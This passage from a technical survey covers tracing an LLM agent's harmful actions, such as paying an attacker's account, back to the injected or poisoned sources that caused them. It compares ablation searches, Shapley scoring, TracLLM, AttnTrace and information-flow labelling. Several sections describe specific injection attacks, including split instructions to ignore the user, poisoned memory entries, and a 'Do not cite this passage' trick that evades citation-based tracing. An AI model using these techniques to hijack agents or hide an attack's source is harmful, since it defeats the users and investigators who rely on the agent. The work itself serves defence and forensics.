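The sum runs over the agents p, where r̂_p is the responsibility the method assigns to agent p and r_p is the reference value. The reference values build on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but also account for whether each agent broke a duty.

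| Method | Average responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Single-site scoring, which changes one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with duties and access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but no access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Audita's causal analysis can represent joint causes, but when it ignores duties it has the same error as single-site scoring (0.408), so missing joint causes does not explain that error. Audita's improvement comes from its duty rules, and the reference values also incorporate duties. The ranking of methods depends on the model. These results are for Qwen2.5 72B, but with the 7-billion-parameter version, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

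Du and Chen's simulated robot accidents are a clearer test of one-at-a-time methods. They built these cases, called CulpaBench, from patterns in 42 public accident records. In one group, two commands are each enough to cause the accident, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Deleting just one command doesn't prevent the accident, so a method that relies on such deletions scores both commands 0, for an error of |0 − 1/2| + |0 − 1/2| = 1. Single-site scoring had an error of 1 in this group. Its error was 0 in a simpler group, where the harm came through a chain of delegated commands.

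Audita had no error in any of the five groups. This result confirms that the software calculates what it is meant to, but the result doesn't test Audita's ideas about causation and duty, because the reference values rest on the same ideas. Du and Chen also chose how many cases of each kind to generate, so the simulations can't show how often redundancy occurs.

### What TaintBench leaves out

A benchmark could help by including attacks with known joint causes, but TaintBench, which Cai and colleagues built to test NeuroTaint, has no such category. They group its 200 scenarios with a real flow by the evidence needed to detect it:

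| Evidence needed | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token copied | 15 | 15 |
| Matching text | 45 | 45 |
| Matching meaning | 85 | 75 |
| "Multi-fragment" coverage | 15 | 15 |
| Steering | 40 | 37 |

The fragments in each multi-fragment scenario all belong to one source, so these scenarios test NeuroTaint's chunk-by-chunk search for copied content, not its rule of reporting two sources when they jointly cause a decision. The results therefore have no separate category for that rule, and NeuroTaint's recall of 0.935 doesn't show how well the rule works.

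TaintBench includes 14 controls labelled "multi-source / topical-overlap", in which the source and the tool call concern similar subjects but no content or influence passes between them. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 of these, but only 1 of the 140 ordinary controls. FIDES also wrongly flagged 9 of the 14.

These 14 errors account for most of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms. Without them, its precision would have been 187/189, or 0.989, instead of 0.921. The precision depends heavily on how many controls of this kind Cai and colleagues happened to include, and a benchmark with more of them would have produced a much lower figure.

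They attribute most of the false alarms to similar subject matter, or to content that the model could have produced from general knowledge, and do not connect the errors to the rule for joint causes. In describing the benchmark's design, they call the same 14 scenarios simply "topical-overlap" controls, so the results do not establish that having several sources caused the errors. Still, an investigator with six web pages about the same supplier should not treat a match in meaning as proof that all six contributed.

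### One primary cause for each run

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark for tracing an agent's behaviour to earlier parts of its run. It contains 1,351 runs, of which 532 ended in an unsafe action. Each run is a sequence of components, such as user messages, memory entries and tool calls with their results. Exactly one component per run is labelled as the primary cause.

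Chen and colleagues decided against labelling several causes as an unordered set because it would not distinguish the component that most directly determined the action from those that passed on information or prepared for the action. They also expected that annotators would agree less often. For unsafe actions, they instead record other contributing components in ordered chains. An attack chain traces how the attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain lists the steps that carried out the harmful action.

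In one example, a conversation builds up a false pretext before a later user message leads the agent to access credentials. The later message is labeled the primary cause, the earlier messages the attack chain, and the tool calls that follow the execution chain. These labels describe the sequence well, but they do not show whether the later message would have worked without the pretext.

In the refund example, if the payment requires both A and B, the benchmark's format labels one the primary cause and puts the other in a chain. If either is enough on its own, the format still requires one primary cause. A method that ranks the other source first would then be marked wrong, although both had the same effect.

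Attack chains appear in 127 of the unsafe runs (24%) and execution chains in 215 (40%). Neither figure measures how often several untrusted sources acted jointly, because a chain can consist of the agent's own steps. Annotators labeled the runs with help from a language model and did not replay them to confirm that each component mattered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

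For unsafe actions, a leave-one-out score similar to the one in *CausalArmor* ranked the labelled primary cause first in 54.1% of runs. The figure was 85.2% when the cause came immediately before the action and 36.8% when other components came between them.

The results for chains differed even more. Averaged over the three collections of runs, the score placed about 77% of the components in execution chains among its top three, but only about 23% of those in attack chains. One possible reason is that early components act through later ones, as the policy page did in the refund case. Redundancy could also explain the gap, or some labelled components may have made no difference. Leave-one-out scores cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would require replays from earlier points in the run and replays with several components neutralised together.

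## Testing groups of sources

In two of the refund patterns, neutralising any single source does not stop the payment, and no source produces it alone. To find the causes, the investigator has to neutralise several sources at once. Eight sources can be intact or neutralised in 256 combinations, so it makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest replays and stop once the results identify the causes.

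### Neutralising everything

The group test that takes the least compute neutralises all the tainted sources together. AttriGuard similarly rewrites every tool result at once, but it leaves facts such as account numbers in place.

If the attacker still receives the money as often as in the untouched replays, the investigator should usually stop blaming these sources. The payment may come from the user's request, a trusted source or the model's own tendencies. Before ruling the sources out, though, the investigator should check the agent's reasoning, earlier tool calls and memory for copies of the attacker's account number, remove any copies and repeat the test. The list of tainted sources may also be incomplete.

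The survival rate may also fall without reaching zero, which does not necessarily mean that the removal partly failed. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) present TracLLM, a method for tracing a model's output to particular texts in a long context. In one test, they planted three false documents per question in a knowledge base so that a Llama model would give a wrong answer of their choice. On one set of questions, the model gave that answer 68% of the time. After they removed the five texts that TracLLM ranked highest, it still did so 19% of the time, close to the 17% rate with no planted documents.

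The rate with every tainted source neutralised is the floor for later comparisons. If the attacker receives the money in 90% of untouched replays and 30% of replays with all those sources neutralised, the sources together account for the 60-percentage-point difference.

### Getting more from the one-at-a-time tests

The next step is to run single-source ablation and the solo tests. For eight sources, these take 16 conditions beyond the two controls. Sometimes one more condition is enough to finish the investigation.

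Suppose neutralising either A or B alone stops the payment, but neutralising any other single source does not. The investigator then keeps only A and B. If the agent still pays, {A, B} is the only minimal sufficient set, because every minimal sufficient set must contain both A and B, and a larger set would include a source that isn't needed.

If the agent does not pay, some other source is involved, but another can take its place. For example, the policy page may send the agent to a directory with two entries, both listing the attacker's account. The agent pays only if it has the page and at least one entry, so single-source ablation identifies only the page.

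A similar check works for redundant causes. Suppose A and B each produce the payment alone. The investigator neutralises both and leaves everything else intact. If the payment stops, {A} and {B} are the only minimal sufficient sets. If it continues, some combination of the other sources can also produce it.

### The cost of larger tests

When these checks do not settle the question, the investigator could test every pair of sources, or every subset. The table shows how many replays this would take for eight sources, using two of the replay counts from the earlier sample-size calculations.

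| What the investigator neutralises | Conditions | Total at 20 replays each | Total at 62 replays each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source | 8 | 160 | 496 |
| Each pair | 28 | 560 | 1,736 |
| Every subset | 256 | 5,120 | 15,872 |

Removing each pair of sources in turn would reveal the blocking sets in both unresolved refund patterns. It would still miss three copies of the same malicious page, because one copy would remain in every test. Forty emails also make 780 pairs to test. A search that uses each result to choose the next test can require far fewer tests.

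### Searching by deletion

Deletion search finds one minimal sufficient set in a single pass. The investigator starts with all the tainted sources intact and neutralises them one at a time. If the agent still takes the harmful action, the source stays neutralised for the rest of the search. Otherwise, the investigator restores it before testing the next one. The sources still intact at the end form the set.

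Here is the search for the refund that depends on either "A and B" or "C and D", taking the sources in alphabetical order:

| Source tested | Sources left intact | Does the agent pay the attacker? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | Yes | Leave A out |
| B | C, D | Yes | Leave B out |
| C | D | No | Restore C |
| D | C | No | Restore D |

After four probes, the search returns {C, D}. This answer is correct but incomplete, because the search broke the other pair, {A, B}, when it left out A. If it tested the sources in reverse order, it would return {A, B} and miss {C, D}. If the company took down only the help article and the invoice archive, the policy page would still send agents to the attacker's account in the directory.

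With noisy replays, the investigator needs a rule for deciding whether the action has survived, such as a survival rate above a threshold fixed in advance. Comparing each rate only with the previous one would let the rate drift downwards. In the earlier example of five emails urging a payment, the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.88, 0.62 and then 0.27 as the investigator neutralises one, two and then three of them. With a threshold of 0.5, the search ends with three emails. Any three would do, so there are ten minimal sufficient sets. With a threshold of 0.8, the search ends with four emails, and there are five such sets.

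Errors also accumulate over a search. If each of eight decisions has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is about 34%. The investigator should therefore test the final set again with fresh replays, both with the whole set intact and with each member neutralised in turn.

### Testing sources in blocks

Removing sources one at a time is slow when there are hundreds and only a few matter. Delta debugging, a method from software testing, tries to remove large blocks first. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used it to shorten inputs that made programs fail. It reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to 3, and 896 lines of HTML to the single line that caused the failure.

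Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, sets out the steps. Applied to an agent's sources, they are:

1. Split the sources into two blocks and replay the agent with each block alone. If the action occurs, continue with that block and discard the rest.
2. Otherwise, neutralise each block while keeping all the others. If the action still occurs, discard the neutralised block.
3. If neither step removes anything, split the sources into smaller blocks and try again, until each block contains one source.

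The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one source from the set stops the action, but removing several together might not. Ruling that out would require testing every smaller subset, which takes more than a thousand tests for a set of ten sources.

Working in blocks doesn't always save effort. In one of Zeller's examples, a failure requires three changes out of eight, and delta debugging takes 19 tests to find them, while deletion search would take 8. Delta debugging does better when a small part of a long list is enough to cause the failure, because each test that reproduces the failure then eliminates a large share of the list.

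Delta debugging also allows for tests that neither reproduce the failure nor run properly, which Zeller calls "unresolved". A replay in which the agent stops to ask where to send the refund is one example. The search can treat such a replay as one without a payment, but the investigator should count these replays separately, because a large number may mean that the placeholders are disrupting the agent.

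QuickXplain, a method for explaining why a set of constraints has no solution, also works in blocks. The investigator can rank the sources, for example by how suspicious they look, and the method favours the higher-ranked ones. Adapted to an agent, it first keeps the higher-ranked half and neutralises the lower-ranked half. If the action still occurs, it discards the lower-ranked half. If not, it keeps the higher-ranked half in place while it finds which members of the lower-ranked half are necessary. It then keeps only those members and searches the higher-ranked half for the other sources the action needs.

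Suppose the sources for the refund with two pairs are ranked alphabetically. The agent pays with only A and B intact, so QuickXplain discards C and D. It then finds that neither A nor B is enough alone, and returns {A, B} after three tests. Deletion search returned {C, D} from the same list because it tries to remove A first, whereas QuickXplain tries to keep it.

This search saves more tests on longer lists. If a payment requires two emails out of 32, one in each half of the list, the search takes 10 to 18 tests, depending on where the emails are, while deletion search takes 32.

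### Finding the remaining sets

Each of these searches returns one set. An investigator can find the others by using the relationship between minimal sufficient sets and minimal blocking sets.

A blocking set has to break every minimal sufficient set, so it contains at least one source from each. For {A, B} and {C, D}, this gives the four minimal blocking sets found earlier: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Conversely, the payment goes through only if at least one source from each blocking set remains intact. The minimal sets that meet this condition are {A, B} and {C, D}.

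A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Each of these two collections consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the same duality for classifiers. In its example, a classifier outputs 1 if its first two inputs are both 1 or its third input is 1. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 0, it outputs 0. Holding the second and third inputs at 0 guarantees this output, and changing either one alone alters it. The one sufficient set {2, 3} therefore corresponds to two blocking sets, {2} and {3}.

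Researchers use this duality to list all the sets without testing every combination. For the refund, the investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Run a deletion search, which returns {C, D}.
2. Choose sources that would break every sufficient set found so far, with none to spare. {C} would do. Neutralise it and restore everything else.
3. The agent still pays, so another sufficient set must exist. A deletion search among A, B and D returns {A, B}.
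4. Neutralise each combination that would break both known sets, with none to spare. These are the four pairs listed above, and each one stops the payment.

The search is then complete, because at least one of those four tests would have left any undiscovered sufficient set intact. Some of the tests repeat conditions from the second deletion search, so the whole procedure takes 10 conditions besides the two controls, compared with 14 for testing every other subset. With four irrelevant sources added, the procedure would take 18 conditions, compared with 254 for testing every other subset.

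The saving almost disappears when there are many sufficient sets. If any four of eight sources are enough to cause the action, there are 70 minimal sufficient sets, and listing them takes nearly as many tests as trying every subset. The rule ("any four") is then more useful than the list.

Jiang and colleagues write sufficient sets as a logical formula, which for this refund would be "(A and B) or (C and D)". They simplify it where possible, so that "(A and B) or B" becomes "B". To avoid rerunning the system, they have a language model read one run and judge which earlier statements supported each later one. In a medical workflow with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every combination, and the rankings of the agents from the two methods had a correlation of 0.814. An investigator could use such a formula to decide what to test, but it cannot replace the tests,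 because the log of one run may contain no trace of a backup route that the agent never took.

### Sources that prevent the action

The shortcuts, deletion search and the duality all assume that adding a source never prevents the action. A source that contains a warning breaks this assumption.

Suppose the directory entry (B) lists the attacker's account, an email (W) warns that the account is fraudulent, and a note (N) falsely claims that the company has resolved the problem. The agent pays if B is intact, unless it sees the warning without the note. In the original run, it read all three and paid.

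Single-source ablation finds that both the directory entry (B) and the note (N) were necessary, the note because neutralising it lets the warning (W) take effect. A deletion search that tests B, W and N in that order returns only {B}. It keeps B and removes W, after which N no longer matters, so it removes N too. The directory entry is enough by itself, but the result omits the note that made the original attack work.

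If the search tests N first, it keeps N because the warning is still present. It then removes the warning, keeps B and returns {B, N}. This set is not minimal, because B alone would be enough. Delta debugging would test N again after removing the warning and end with {B}. The duality also fails here, since removing N blocks the original payment but {N} shares no member with the sufficient set {B}.

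An investigator can detect the problem in two ways. First, if single-source ablation identifies a necessary source that the search leaves out, the assumption is false. Second, the investigator can return each discarded source to the final set, one at a time. Adding W to {B} stops the payment and exposes the warning. With eight sources, this second check takes at most seven more conditions. The investigator can then keep W intact in every replay and repeat the search among the other sources, which gives {B, N}. These checks can still miss some conflicts, because two sources might prevent the action only when both are present.

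### Shapley values and interactions

Some methods give each source a score instead of listing sets. One common choice is the Shapley value, from game theory. Imagine starting with every source neutralised and restoring them in a random order. A source's Shapley value is the average amount by which restoring it raises the survival rate:

φ_i = Σ [|R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [f(R ∪ {i}) − f(R)]

f(R) is the survival rate when only the sources in R are intact, and n is the number of sources. The sum covers every set R that does not contain source i. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the sources in R come before i.

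With two sources, each comes first in half of the orders, so the value for A is

φ_A = ½ × [f(A) − f(none)] + ½ × [f(AB) − f(B)]

If the payment needs both A and B, restoring A first adds nothing and restoring it second adds 1, so A's Shapley value is 1/2. If either source is enough, restoring A first adds 1 and restoring it second adds nothing, so the value is still 1/2. B has the same value as A in both cases. Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish a conjunction, where the company can prevent the payment by removing one source, from redundant causes, where it must remove both.

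An interaction term does distinguish them:

interaction = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(none)

| Pattern | f(none) | f(A) | f(B) | f(AB) | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 for A, 1 for B | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | +1 |
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 each | −1 |

A positive interaction means that the sources have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they duplicate each other. The Shapley value loses this information because, in the formula used by Jiang and colleagues, it adds half of the interaction to each source's separate effect. The result is 1/2 for both the conjunction (0 + 1/2) and the redundant causes (1 − 1/2).

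With more than two sources, the interaction between A and B also depends on the others. For example, an agent might make a payment only when A and B are both intact or C and D are both intact. If C and D are neutralised, the interaction between A and B is +1. If C and D are intact, the agent pays in all four conditions, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1, or 0. An investigator who measured the interaction only in the original context would miss that A and B can act jointly.

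Each of the five emails adds the same amount to the log-odds of the payment, regardless of the others. On the probability scale, however, two emails have an interaction of +0.14 when the other three are neutralised and −0.17 when the other three are intact. The two seem to reinforce each other in the first case and duplicate each other in the second, so a small interaction in either direction is weak evidence about how the sources combine.

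Interactions also take many replays to measure, because each one combines four survival rates that have their own errors. With 62 replays per condition, the margin of error can be as large as ±0.25. That is small enough to distinguish an interaction of +1 from one of −1, but too large to interpret the emails' interactions.

### Searching a long context with TracLLM

Calculating exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of sources, so software usually samples random orders instead. Even sampling may take a lot of work when a long document contains hundreds of passages. To reduce that work, TracLLM scores groups of passages before individual ones. It splits the context into more than K groups, where K is the number of texts it will report, and scores each group. It then keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats until every group contains a single text.

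With 200 texts, 20 random orders and K set to 5, Shapley scoring takes roughly 1,200 model runs with this procedure, compared with 4,000 for scoring every text separately. If groups were only scored alone, a group containing half of a two-part attack would score close to zero, and the search might discard it. Shapley scoring also measures what a group adds when other groups are present.

In the full system, Wang, Zou and colleagues replace the ordinary Shapley value with an average of only the largest 20% of a text's contributions, because the rest often come from orders in which its partner was missing. They then take the highest of this score, a solo score and twice the leave-one-out score. These changes help to find texts that act jointly, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect. Each source would score 2 in the "and" refund and 1 in the "or" refund, instead of 1/2 in both.

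With exact Shapley values, the search provably finds every relevant text when the output requires all the texts in a set, or when any one of them is enough, provided K is at least as large as the set. The proof does not cover two separate pairs, either of which is enough to cause the payment. If one group contained B, C and D, it would produce the payment by itself, and a group containing only A would add nothing, so the search could drop A.

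To test joint causes, Wang, Zou and colleagues planted pairs of texts that were meant to mislead the model only in combination. In one pair, the first text said that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the second told the model to ignore the user's question and output Bob's favourite phrase. In the other pair, the first text attributed a false claim to an entertainment magazine, and the second told the model to take its answer from that magazine. With GPT-4o mini, the first attack succeeded 65% of the time and the second 75%.

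| Method | Recall, Bob's phrase | Precision | Recall, magazine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo scoring | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| TracLLM | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

These results are good evidence that solo scoring fails on conjunctive causes and that a search can find them. Precision is low mostly because TracLLM reports five texts even when an attacker planted only two. The experiment did not include leave-one-out scoring, which should also do well on a plain conjunction.

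TracLLM also worked on an agent that handles medical records. With three poisoned entries among the 50 in the agent's memory, the attack succeeded 93% of the time. The five entries that TracLLM ranked highest included all three poisoned ones, and the attack never succeeded after those five were removed.

### Fitting a linear model

*ContextCite* (2024) describes another way to avoid testing every combination. The software repeatedly removes a random selection of sources and records how likely the model is to produce the same output without them. It then fits a linear surrogate, a simple formula that approximates these results by adding up the weights of the sources still present. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context with 98 sentences.

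Each weight estimates the effect of removing one source, averaged over many combinations of the others. Redundant causes therefore receive some weight, which they would not in single-source ablation. But a formula that only adds weights cannot represent how sources combine. Fitting one to the four conditions of the "A and B" refund gives

−0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

where A and B are 1 if the source is intact and 0 if not. For "A or B", the result is

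0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B

The weights are identical, and only the constant differs. An investigator could use the same replays to fit a formula that adds a term, A × B, for each pair of sources. The coefficient of this term would be +1 for the conjunction and −1 for the redundant causes. With eight sources, such a formula has 37 coefficients, so it would need more replays than the linear version.

Random selection also makes it hard to find larger sets of sources that act jointly. If each source has a 50% chance of remaining, an attack split across four sources remains complete in 1 of 16 selections on average. In a sample of 32 selections, there is about a 13% chance that none contains the complete attack.

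*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that the software has to fit a new formula for every output it explains. The paper proposes AT2, which avoids the repeated fitting by using the language model's attention weights. These are internal numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. AT2 learns from a training set which groups of attention weights are most informative, then uses them to score the sources.

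### Using attention to make a shortlist

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) also use attention weights in *AttnTrace*. They found that attention spreads out when several texts could each produce the output, so every malicious text receives a lower score. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the texts, so that fewer competing texts appear together. It scores each text by its five tokens with the highest attention, then averages the text's scores over the samples.

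On the two-text attacks designed for TracLLM, AttnTrace was faster than TracLLM. For the version with Bob's phrase, AttnTrace took 21.0 seconds per case and TracLLM took 388.5, and both had a recall of 0.98. For the magazine version, AttnTrace took 9.2 seconds with a recall of 0.99, while TracLLM took 150.3 seconds with a recall of 0.91. The two methods come from overlapping teams, so the comparison is less likely to be unfair to TracLLM.

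The comparison also included attacks with five malicious texts, any one of which was generally enough for the attack to succeed. The table gives results for one set of injected instructions and one set of planted documents.

| Method | Recall, instructions | Seconds | Recall, documents | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Solo scoring | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
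| Sampled Shapley values | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AT2 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out missed most of the malicious texts, as expected from the "or" pattern. Solo scoring did well for the same reason. It was also fast, because the model read only one passage at a time. This speed advantage would shrink in an agent replay that replaces the other sources with placeholders of the same length. No method could reach a recall of 1 for the instructions, because some instructions ran across two passages and each method could report only five passages.

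In a harder test, Wang, Geng and colleagues split each malicious instruction into four parts and scattered them through the context. They also removed the user's own instruction, because current models otherwise tended to resist the attack. On three sets of documents, AttnTrace's recall was between 0.77 and 0.87 when it reported five texts, and between 0.88 and 0.98 when it reported ten.

AttnTrace ranks texts but does not identify sufficient or blocking sets, so high scores for A and B do not show whether the harmful action required both. It also requires access to a model's attention weights, so for commercial models it substitutes those of a small Llama model. When GPT-5 was the target, removing the five highest-ranked texts lowered the success rate of injected instructions from 60% to zero. This supports using the substitute to find suspect texts but does not show how those texts combined.

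Asking a model to cite the texts behind its answer would take even less computation, but an attacker can interfere with the citations. When Wang, Zou and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to planted documents, GPT-4o's recall on one set of questions fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

An investigator with hundreds of passages can use AttnTrace or TracLLM to choose perhaps eight, then test those by replaying the agent. Before searching for sets among the eight, the investigator should neutralise all of them together. If the agent still makes the payment, the shortlist is missing at least one sufficient set. The investigator should then leave the eight neutralised, rank the remaining passages and add the new suspects to the shortlist. Wang, Zou and colleagues repeated TracLLM in this way when they injected ten instructions but let it report only five texts at a time. The process took an average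 of 2.11 rounds, found 80% of the malicious passages and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

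## Deciding what to report

After the replays, the investigator has to turn survival rates and sets of sources into an answer that someone else can act on. NeuroTaint, by Cai and colleagues, reports the source with the highest causal score, unless two sources jointly caused the decision, in which case it reports both.

The description of the rule doesn't explain how NeuroTaint recognises a joint cause. It could compare the probes. If the judge model predicts that neutralising A would have stopped the payment, and predicts the same for B, both sources were necessary. But NeuroTaint would then report both whenever two probes gave this result, and the highest score would almost never decide which source to report. Comparing the probes would also miss redundant causes.

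Even when NeuroTaint reports both sources, someone who has to stop the next payment can't tell whether to remove one or both unless the report also states how the sources are related.

### Five possible answers

The table compares five forms of answer for the refund, assuming noiseless tests.

| Form of answer | If the payment needed both A and B | If either A or B was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Top source | A or B, whichever scores higher | None, or an arbitrary choice |
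| Every source over a threshold | A, B | None, with single-source scores |
| Named set | "A together with B" | "A or B, each enough alone" |
| Every tainted source that reached the sink | A, B and any others the agent read | The same list |
| Undetermined | What remains open, and why | What remains open, and why |

With Shapley values, the threshold would list A and B in both cases. Only the named set tells the reader how the sources combined.

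*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this kind of answer. One of its test questions asks for the social security numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A contains both facts about the first person. B contains the second person's number, C contains that person's birth date, and D contains both. The correct output is {ABC, AD}, meaning that either A, B and C together or A and D together are enough to answer the question. Removing only A makes the full answer unavailable because A is in both sets, but removing only D does not, because A, B and C remain.

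Their software looks for smaller groups of documents that leave the model almost as likely to give the same answer. Each question came with 14 documents, which can form 16,384 combinations. With a small Llama 2 model, the software found exactly the right sets for 85.94% of 64 questions. Asking the model which documents had influenced it worked for only 1.59% of questions, or 12.70% with a model ten times larger. These were simple lookups with known answers, and the results depended heavily on how large a drop in likelihood the researchers allowed. Accuracy on real attacks could therefore be much lower.

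Siddiqui and colleagues also have a safeguard that an investigator lacks. They choose one of the sets, rerun the model with only the documents that set allows, and return the new answer, which depends only on those documents even if the analysis was wrong. An investigator cannot replace a payment that has already gone out, so a wrong set would stay in the report unless fresh replays exposed the error.

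An answer of "undetermined" is more useful when it includes what the evidence does establish. Du and Chen's system, Audita, gives each agent a range for its degree of responsibility. The lower end is the responsibility that the surviving evidence establishes, and the range widens when messages are missing. They prove that deleting messages can reduce the lower end but cannot bring the upper end below its original value, so destroying evidence can create uncertainty but cannot prove innocence. The proof requires signed messages in a sealed record, which most agents don't have, but any investigator can report a range. For example, if the log of the directory lookup is missing, an investigator might report that B was necessary and that A's role could be anything from none to necessary.

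### Matching the answer to its use

A monitoring system can hold a payment without naming any source, but the people who clean up afterwards need to know which sets of sources caused the action, because the repair depends on how the sources combined.

With a conjunction, the company can remove whichever source is easier to remove, but an attacker can reuse the other. If the attacker wrote the policy page and it stays online, a new attack needs only another false directory entry. With redundant causes, the company has to remove both.

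A report that lists only "A, B" doesn't show whether the harmful action needed both sources (a conjunction) or whether either was enough (redundancy). A reader who wrongly assumes a conjunction may remove one source and leave the attack working. If the reader instead mistakes a conjunction for redundancy, they may remove both sources when removing one would have been enough, and one of them may be an honest policy page that other agents rely on.

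### How certain to be before naming a source

Naming a source that had no effect is a false accusation, and leaving out a source that did have an effect is a miss. Let c_f be the cost of a false accusation, c_m the cost of a miss, and p the probability that the source was a cause. The expected cost of naming it is (1 − p)c_f, and the expected cost of leaving it out is p × c_m. Naming the source is the cheaper choice when

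(1 − p)c_f < p × c_m

which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. How bad each error is depends on what happens to a source once it is named, so the same evidence can justify one response and not another. The ratios in this table are only illustrative.

| What happens to a named source | Cost of a miss : cost of a false accusation | Name the source if p exceeds |
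|---|---|---|
| The system holds the payment for a quick check | 99 : 1 | 0.01 |
| The agent stops reading the page | 9 : 1 | 0.10 |
| The company accuses a supplier of fraud | 1 : 9 | 0.90 |

Here p is the probability that the source was a cause, not the size of its effect. A source that lowers the survival rate by 0.1 may be almost certain to have had some effect, while a large estimated effect may come from only three replays. NeuroTaint's causal score can't be used as p either, because it is uncalibrated.

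One way to estimate p is to combine the replay result with an expectation from before the test. Suppose an agent read forty emails and the investigator expects about two of them to have mattered, so each starts with a probability of 0.05. The test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. After a positive result, the probability is

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46

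This is enough to stop the agent from reading the email, but not to accuse its sender. A second positive result from fresh replays raises the probability to 0.93, provided the two tests do not share an error such as a badly chosen placeholder.

A negative result lowers the probability that the source was necessary by itself to about 0.01, but it is not evidence against the source being a redundant cause.

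The values of c_f and c_m also help to decide when to stop testing. The expected loss from deciding now is the smaller of (1 − p)c_f and p × c_m, and even a perfect test could save no more than this. At p = 0.46 and c_m = 9c_f, naming the email has the smaller expected loss, 0.54c_f. Further replays that cost more than this are not worth running. If they cost less and there is time to run them, "undetermined" is a reasonable interim answer.

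### Label creep

When missing a cause would be serious, one option is to list every tainted source that reached the sink. Systems for information-flow control, which attach labels to data and restrict where labelled data may go, often do something similar by giving an operation's output the most restrictive label among its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper behind FIDES, does this for a model's responses and describes the approach as sound but possibly "overly conservative".

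The labels then spread, which security researchers call label creep. If an agent reads forty emails and saves a one-line summary, the summary gets all forty labels, and so does anything the agent later writes from it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data is labeled "everything" and the labels are useless. An investigator who listed sources this way would have a complete list but no help in choosing among them.

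In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in teams of agents, without running a language model. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. The label passed to every agent that received or relayed the data. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced the label or came from an agent already carrying it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

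With four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central agent raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. Using more agents or giving the sensitive tools to particular agents lowered the share. Neither change prevented the spread, partly because the simulation had no way of removing a label. The result still suggests that reorganising the agents does not replace finding out which inputs mattered.

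*GIF* (2026) proposes a graded score instead of such labels. It measures how much a small change to each part of the input shifts the model's output probabilities, and treats parts with little effect as carrying little information. The score could miss redundant causes, as single-source ablation does.

### Honest sources that look guilty

Reporting only the sources whose influence exceeds a threshold shortens the list, but legitimate sources can still exceed it, as many legitimate tool results did in the matched cases that Ahad and colleagues constructed. The score was still somewhat useful because unauthorised actions looked more suspicious overall.

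They also measured the practical effect of acting on such signals by testing AgentWatcher, a monitor that checks the most influential text against written rules. Without the monitor, 16% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 60% of its tasks. With it, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell to 28%. AgentWatcher distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions when the outside text agreed with the user's request, but flagged both when the text conflicted with it.

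Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one run in 100 contains an attack, and the monitor also lowers task completion by 32 percentage points in ordinary runs. Over 100 runs, it would prevent an average of 0.16 successful attacks, and the agent would complete 32 fewer tasks, or 200 fewer for each attack prevented. That might be acceptable for an agent that moves large sums of money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

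### Making an innocent source necessary

An attacker can also make an innocent party a genuine cause of the harm. Du and Chen describe a team of agents in which a malicious insider issues the harmful command when a certain colleague's message is present, citing that message as the reason, and otherwise behaves normally. Replays correctly show that the harm would not have occurred without the message, so the colleague's degree of responsibility is 1, even though every record is authentic and every test is accurate.

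In the second attack, the insider arranges events so that the harm will occur unless one innocent agent prevents it. The insider's misconduct need not be on the causal path from that agent to the harm.

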